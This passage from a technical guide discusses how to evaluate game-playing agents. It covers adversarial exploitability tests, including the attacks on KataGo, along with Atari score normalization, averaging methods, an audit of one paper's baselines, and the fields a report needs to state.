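where *v* is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In a symmetrical game, *v* is 0. Rock-paper-scissors shows why ordinary tests can miss it:

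| Strategy | Average against a random player | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | Always paper | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 0 | Always paper | 0.25 |
| A third each | 0 | Any | 0 |

The random player can't tell these strategies apart, although one of them loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern.

In larger games, nobody can calculate the best reply exactly, so researchers train one:

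1. Freeze the agent, so that it stops learning.
2. Train a new agent from many games against the frozen one and nobody else.
3. Stop when the attacker's win rate levels off.
4. Repeat with different random seeds, because some attackers get stuck.

The win rate of an attacker trained against an agent gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since a better attacker might win more. A low win rate may mean that the agent is robust or that the attack was weak, so researchers should report how much training the attacker had.

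DeepMind used a related idea to train AlphaStar. Alongside the main agents, it trained exploiter agents solely to expose the main agents' flaws, and the main agents then practised against them.

### Exploitability in Footsies and a card game

McDonald and colleagues measured exploitability in FootsiesGym, their fighting-game environment, for agents trained with four methods:

- PPO with a fixed bonus for varied play
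- PPO with a larger bonus that shrinks to zero during training
- EMAgnet, which pulls the agent towards an average of its own earlier versions
- PFSP, which plays 80% of its games against the current agent and the rest mostly against saved versions that the agent tends to lose to

They trained each method with five seeds and then trained three best responses, or attackers, against each of the 20 finished agents. Each run lasted 25 million decisions, so the 60 attackers needed 1.5 billion in total, three times as many as the agents they attacked. At the simulator's top speed of 52,500 decisions a second on McDonald and colleagues' workstation, simulating the attackers' decisions would take about eight hours, so the test is practical in a small game.

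All four methods won roughly 85–95% of games against an opponent that pressed random buttons, so that test could not separate them. Games between the agents, 2,400 per pair of methods, gave a clearer order. PFSP beat the other three, and EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO. The order was different against the best responses, which won most consistently against EMAgnet.

PFSP won head to head but was not clearly the least exploitable. It resisted attack significantly better than EMAgnet, but not significantly better than either version of PPO. The head-to-head runner-up was the most exploited. The evidence is modest, since the two significant differences have p-values of 0.048 and 0.045, and McDonald and colleagues describe their methods as only roughly tuned.

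In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated a published attack on ByteRL, the 2022 competition champion in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, and used the same method against two set-ups of his own agent. ByteRL plays without searching ahead. Rubin's agent considers possible turns, samples cards the opponent might hold, and picks the plan with the best average outcome. In training, the attackers won about 90% of their games against ByteRL, but only 62% and 69% against the two set-ups of Rubin's agent.

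In direct play against ByteRL, versions of Rubin's agent won 50.5% and 56.6% of games. Two agents that are almost even against each other can therefore differ by about 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them. The comparison isn't exact, since Rubin gave his agent less information about the opponent's deck in the direct games than in the games against the trained opponent. The set-ups he tested against trained opponents also searched less than the competition's time limit allows, so the exploitability of his strongest version is unknown.

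### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs have long been far stronger than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but could not see its weights.

The attacker, called an adversary, trained on games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new network would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so training began against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win. In the final stages, KataGo also searched more positions per move.

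The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They attacked this patched version with a second adversary, which found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

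| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more helps it against the adversary, but this is not a practical defence because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

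Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating scale cannot describe all these results. Wang and colleagues use this cycle to tell an exploit from ordinary strength, since an attacker that had learned to play better Go would beat the amateurs too.

People can also use the adversary's trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness in ordinary games before.

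### Defences that new attackers got through

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with light search. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program, and the attackers described below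 all used versions of the ring trick.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate when the program searched 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The nine-round defence lost only a small percentage of games to old attackers, but it failed against small changes in the shape of the trap that a person would barely notice. The attacker in the table needed only 26% of the compute that went into the defended program. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of that compute, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A paper that reports an attacker's win rate therefore needs to state both the attacker's training compute and how many positions the defender searched.

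The transformer result also rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play training, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never meet the positions it needs to correct its mistake. They suggest training against more varied opponents and developing faster ways to generate attacks, because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. KataGo's main training run had moved to transformers by September 2026, but that change alone probably won't remove the weakness.

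### How many games, and against whom

Detecting a small difference between strong programs takes many games. Rubin's agent beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games, with a 95% interval from 50.4% to 52.3%. He chose this number of games in advance because 1,000 games would have left an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way, too much to show such a small lead. Stopping as soon as the lead looked significant would have made a false result more likely.

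A team that can run 10,000 games against one opponent can usually spread some of them over a wider pool and train at least one attacker. The paper should then list the win rate and number of games for every pairing, with the exact version and settings of each program. For the attacker, it should also give the training compute and the number of seeds. For tests against people, it should report whether the players knew they faced a program, how often each could play the same agent, and how the developers counted abandoned games.

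## Comparing scores across papers

Papers that copy competing methods' scores from earlier publications usually omit the settings that produced those scores. To judge such a comparison, a reader has to know which human baseline the percentages use, how the paper averaged scores across games, and how much each agent played and under what rules.

### The person behind the 100% mark

Most Atari papers take their human scores from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each time. The tester's average score on each game became the 100% mark for that game. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause or save.

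"Human level" on Atari therefore means the score of one experienced player after two hours of practice, in games limited to five minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, note that most papers at the time let the agent play for 30 minutes. The longer limit raises the agent's score in games where it never dies, but the tester's score stays the same.

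The random-play score that defines 0% can also vary between set-ups. *SLM Lab* (2019), which presents a software library and benchmark results for 62 Atari games, reports that random play averaged 29,473 points on Atlantis in its own set-up. The usual reference scores are 12,850 for random play and 29,028 for the human tester, so the standard formula puts SLM Lab's random player at 103%, slightly better than human.

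### World records and the SABER protocol

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records as a harder reference. The website Twin Galaxies lists records for 58 of the 61 games they tested. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, reached about 200%.

The choice of reference also changes the results for newer agents. The table takes DreamerV3's scores after 200 million frames from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the agent.

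| Game | Tester | World record | DreamerV3 | Against the tester | Against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |
| Atlantis | 29,028 | 10,604,840 | 1,553,222 | 9,521% | 15% |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 801,000 | 419,653 | 1,198% | 52% |
| Boxing | 12 | 100 | 100 | 833% | 100% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 26,432 | 38% | 26% |

Across the whole benchmark, DreamerV3's median is 830% of the human tester's level, compared with 180% for PPO. Measured against human world records, with each game capped at 100%, DreamerV3 averages 38% and PPO averages 21%.

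Normalizing an agent's score by the world record biases it downward, because the record is the best single game anyone has submitted, sometimes after hours of play, while the agent's score is an average over many games. An agent as good as the record holder would therefore usually score below 100%. A paper that calls an agent "superhuman" should state which human score the agent beat.

The records are one part of a protocol that Toromanoff and colleagues call SABER. It keeps the settings that Machado and colleagues recommended but removes the short time cap. An episode ends when the game is over, when the agent has gone five minutes without a reward, or after 100 hours. The five-minute rule is necessary because the emulator sometimes gets stuck. In Battle Zone, 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Researchers report the average score over 100 consecutive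 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so they can't report only the agent's best moment.

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow for 200 million frames under these rules and compared it with the original paper's scores, all measured against the records:

| Rainbow's scores | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 30-minute cap | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
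| Standardised settings, 5-minute cap | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Standardised settings, 30-minute cap | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Standardised settings, no cap | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

With the same 30-minute cap, the standardised settings lowered the median by 1.59 percentage points. When both used the same procedure, Rainbow led DQN by about 1.8 points. A change of settings can therefore hide several years of algorithmic progress or produce a difference that looks like it. Part of the drop may have another cause, since Toromanoff and colleagues used their own implementation of Rainbow and trained it with one seed on most games.

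Removing the cap also reveals differences between agents. Several strong agents had almost identical published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Without a cap, an improved agent called Rainbow-IQN learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five runs, but Rainbow never did.

Another emulator fault appears in longer games. When the score in Asterix passes one million, the counter returns to zero and the agent receives a reward of minus one million. An almost perfect player can therefore end with any total between zero and one million, and a weaker player may have a higher reported score.

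Later agents came much closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with medians between about 25% and 51%, one after 10 billion frames and the others after 200 million.

### One pair of agents, three averages

A paper that covers dozens of games has to combine the scores into one number, and the method it uses can determine which agent ranks first. The table shows two agents from *Optimistic Policy Regularization* on five of the ten games where the paper compares them directly. One is plain PPO, and the other, OPR, is PPO with a small extra reward for actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. Scores are percentages of the tester's level, from one training run each.

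| Game | PPO | OPR |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 41 | 42 |
| Breakout | 294 | 279 |
| Frostbite | 208 | 582 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 71 | 59 |
| Pong | 97 | 54 |
| **Mean** | **142** | **203** |
| **Median** | **97** | **59** |
| **Interquartile mean** | **125** | **131** |

OPR has the higher mean because of Frostbite alone. PPO has the higher median, which is the middle of the five scores and is not affected by how far apart the others are. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Here that leaves the middle three scores, and the two agents' averages are almost equal.

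The mean is especially easy to skew on Atari because the tester barely beat random play on some games. On James Bond, the tester beat random play by only 274 points, so PPO's normalized score is 26,666% and OPR's is 22,528%. Across all ten games, PPO has the higher mean, 2,807% against 2,429%, and James Bond accounts for more than 90% of each.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. It pools the scores of every run on every game and averages the middle half. One extreme game can't dominate the result, as it can with the mean, and the result depends on half of the scores rather than the one or two that determine the median.

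They also recommended computing intervals with the stratified bootstrap. Suppose an agent has five runs on each game. A program draws five of those runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean of the draw. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. A wide interval means another set of seeds could easily have given a different average. With one run per game, every draw is identical and the interval has zero width, so the method can't measure this uncertainty from a single seed.

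Voting methods need no human reference scores and can work with few comparisons. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* reports that one such method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, reached an accurate ranking significantly faster than Elo in tests on data from real Atari agents.

### Auditing a published comparison

The main table in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* reports a median of 148.4% for OPR on 49 games after 10 million decisions. It lists five older agents at 50 million decisions, including PPO at 82.0% and SIL, which imitates its own past successes, at 140.0%. OPR appears to outperform them with a fifth of the training.

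The training budgets are closer in frames than in decisions. An earlier version of the paper equated OPR's 10 million decisions with 40 million frames, which assumes a frame skip of 4. The later version discloses that a built-in skip and a wrapper's skip had multiplied to 16, so OPR trained on 160 million frames. Agents with 50 million decisions and a skip of 4 trained on 200 million frames. OPR therefore used a fifth of the decisions but four fifths of the frames, and the paper states that this is not a matched test of sample efficiency.

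The label of 50 million decisions fits four of the five older agents, but not PPO. The paper credits its PPO scores to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), where the agent trained for 10 million decisions, or 40 million frames. DeepMind trained DQN for 50 million decisions, and Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained SIL and two related agents for as long in *Self-Imitation Learning*.

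| Setting | OPR | PPO as labelled | PPO in its original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| Total frame skip | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Game frames | 160 million | 200 million | 40 million |
| Playing time | 31 days | 39 days | 8 days |
| Sticky actions | 25% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seeds | 1 | Not stated | 3 |
| Network | 15-layer residual network | Not stated | Small convolutional network |
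| Score taken from | 10 test episodes | Not stated | Last 100 training episodes |

OPR made the same number of decisions as the original PPO and played four times as much, so the claim that it needed fewer interactions does not hold for this baseline.

The copied scores don't match their source either. The table gives PPO 339 points on Breakout and 5,046 on Beam Rider, while Schulman and colleagues reported 274.8 and 1,590. It also gives PPO a score on Hero, which their results don't include. Eight of the last ten games have round scores such as 35,000 or 5,000, which look more like estimates than averages of measured games. The earlier version of the paper described PPO as the researchers' own implementation, trained for 10 million steps, so some of the numbers may come from that implementation.

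The DQN column has similar problems. Its median is 46.5%, although the 2015 paper cited for it reported more than 75% on over half of the same 49 games. DQN and another agent, ACPER, have identical scores on 13 games, including 58,012 on Atlantis and 21,798 on Video Pinball, so at least one of the two columns must contain values copied by mistake.

Replacing the PPO column with the original scores changes the summary little. On the 48 games that both papers cover, the original PPO has a median of about 78%, and OPR scores higher on 35 of them, compared with the paper's count of 36 of 49. The corrected column still isn't a fair baseline, because the original PPO agent had a quarter of the play and a much smaller network. PPO's scores also vary between implementations at the same budget. *SLM Lab*, for example, reports 443 on Breakout for 40 million frames.

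The episode cap probably explains why OPR scored 869,070 on Atlantis, below the original PPO's 2,311,815. Toromanoff and colleagues consider the original PPO's score almost certainly wrong because no agent could reach it in 30 minutes. OPR's score is close to what Hundal and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO with a 30-minute cap.

OPR's own median of 148.4% depends on a single run of one game. The median of 49 games is the 25th score in order, which here is OPR's score of −0.8 on Tennis. If OPR had scored about three points lower in that game, the median would have been 127.9%. The paper reports that using all 56 games instead of 49 lowers the median to 127.5%. It also reports no significant difference between OPR and SIL, which OPR beat on only 26 of the 49 games.

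### What the matched reruns show

The researchers also retrained PPO with the same network, frame skip, stickiness and 160 million frames as OPR, on ten games with three seeds. These are the medians over the ten games:

| Seed | PPO | OPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 152.6% | 156.6% | +4.0 |
| 43 | 152.3% | 109.1% | −43.2 |
| 44 | 123.0% | 174.1% | +51.1 |
| Average | 142.7% | 146.6% | +4.0 |

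The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −113 to +121 points, so we can't tell from the reruns whether the extra reward helps or hurts. If its true effect were 20 points, detecting it reliably would take about 44 seeds per agent. At the paper's figure of roughly 20 GPU-hours per run, testing both agents on all ten games would take 17,600 GPU-hours.

The order of averaging also matters. Averaging the three medians gives OPR a lead of 4 points. Averaging the seeds within each game first and then taking the median gives a lead of 21 points (163% against 143%). Pooling all 30 runs into an interquartile mean gives 18 points (171% against 154%). All three figures come from the same runs, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could report either a negligible gain or a respectable one.

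A variant that switches off the extra reward when it seems unhelpful averaged 160.1% and beat PPO on two of the three seeds. Its average lead of about 17 points is more encouraging, but the interval around that lead still runs from about −33 to +68 points.

The network made a much clearer difference. With one seed, replacing DQN's small network with the larger one raised plain PPO's median from 56.4% to 152.6%. Most of OPR's lead over older agents may therefore come from the larger network rather than the new method.

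The long frame skip probably helped on some games and hurt on others. Retrained PPO scored 86 on Breakout in the first run, a third of the original PPO's score, despite having four times as much play. On Frostbite it scored 8,963, against 314 for the original. The larger network also affected these scores.

The evidence supports only the claim that PPO with a larger network, a frame skip of 16 and 160 million frames reaches scores comparable to those of the best older agents in the table, with or without the extra reward. It doesn't show that OPR learns from less play, and it is unclear whether OPR improves on PPO at all.

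### Thirty seconds of Atari

AtariBench, which tests vision-language models on 20 Atari games, also compares them with PPO agents that were each trained for one game. Fu and colleagues ran publicly available agents on the 16 games for which they could find one, and these agents ranked first on 14.

Each model or agent played ten runs of 30 seconds per game, and a new game started immediately whenever one ended. This keeps playing time equal, but skills that help only late in a game never count. An agent that can survive for half an hour also gets little credit for it, because an agent that dies loses only the time needed to restart.

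The runs used ten different seeds but no sticky actions. A player that always makes the same choices could therefore repeat one game ten times, so the ten runs may provide less evidence than they seem to.

The comparison doesn't equalise training, because the PPO agents had practised their game while the models received written instructions and a few recent clips, so it can't show which system learns faster. But the clock stopped while the models computed, which removed their biggest disadvantage, and they still lost on most games. The claim that specialised agents played the opening seconds of these games better than the tested models is well supported. A test over full games with sticky actions could give different margins.

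Fu and colleagues order the models by their average rank across games, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at the top. Average ranks don't require human reference scores, but like Elo ratings they depend on which other models are in the table.

### Fields a report must state

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact game version and environment name | Assuming that two versions share the same default settings |
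| Total frame skip, frame rate and action interval | Taking a skip of 16 for a skip of 4 |
| Training budget in both frames and decisions | Reading 160 million frames of play as 40 million |
| Discount per decision | Crediting a method for a longer planning horizon |
| Sticky-action probability and starting rule | Mistaking a memorised sequence for skill |
| Episode cap, treatment of lost lives and action set | Mistaking longer games for better play |
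| Paused clock, latency injection or live clock, and the action used when none is ready | Assuming that the best player in a paused game is also the best in real time |
| Host, measured delays and skipped ticks | Mistaking a faster computer for a better agent |
| Reaction delay and action caps, including over short periods | Hiding superhuman bursts behind a human average |
| Hardware and time per move during play | Treating a rating as valid at every thinking time |
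| Opponents, their versions and the number of games against each | Taking wins over one script for general strength |
| Human and random reference scores, and how long the human played | Calling an agent superhuman because it beat one tester's five-minute score |
| Number of seeds and the point in training when the score was taken | Reporting a lucky run or an agent's best moment |
| Game list, score for each game, averaging method and interval | Letting one game or a convenient average pick the winner |
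| Network, pretraining and human data | Crediting a new method for a larger network or extra data |
| Source, budget and settings of every copied score | Comparing an agent with a baseline that had a quarter of the play |
| Results of baselines rerun in the same code | Crediting a new method for differences between implementations |
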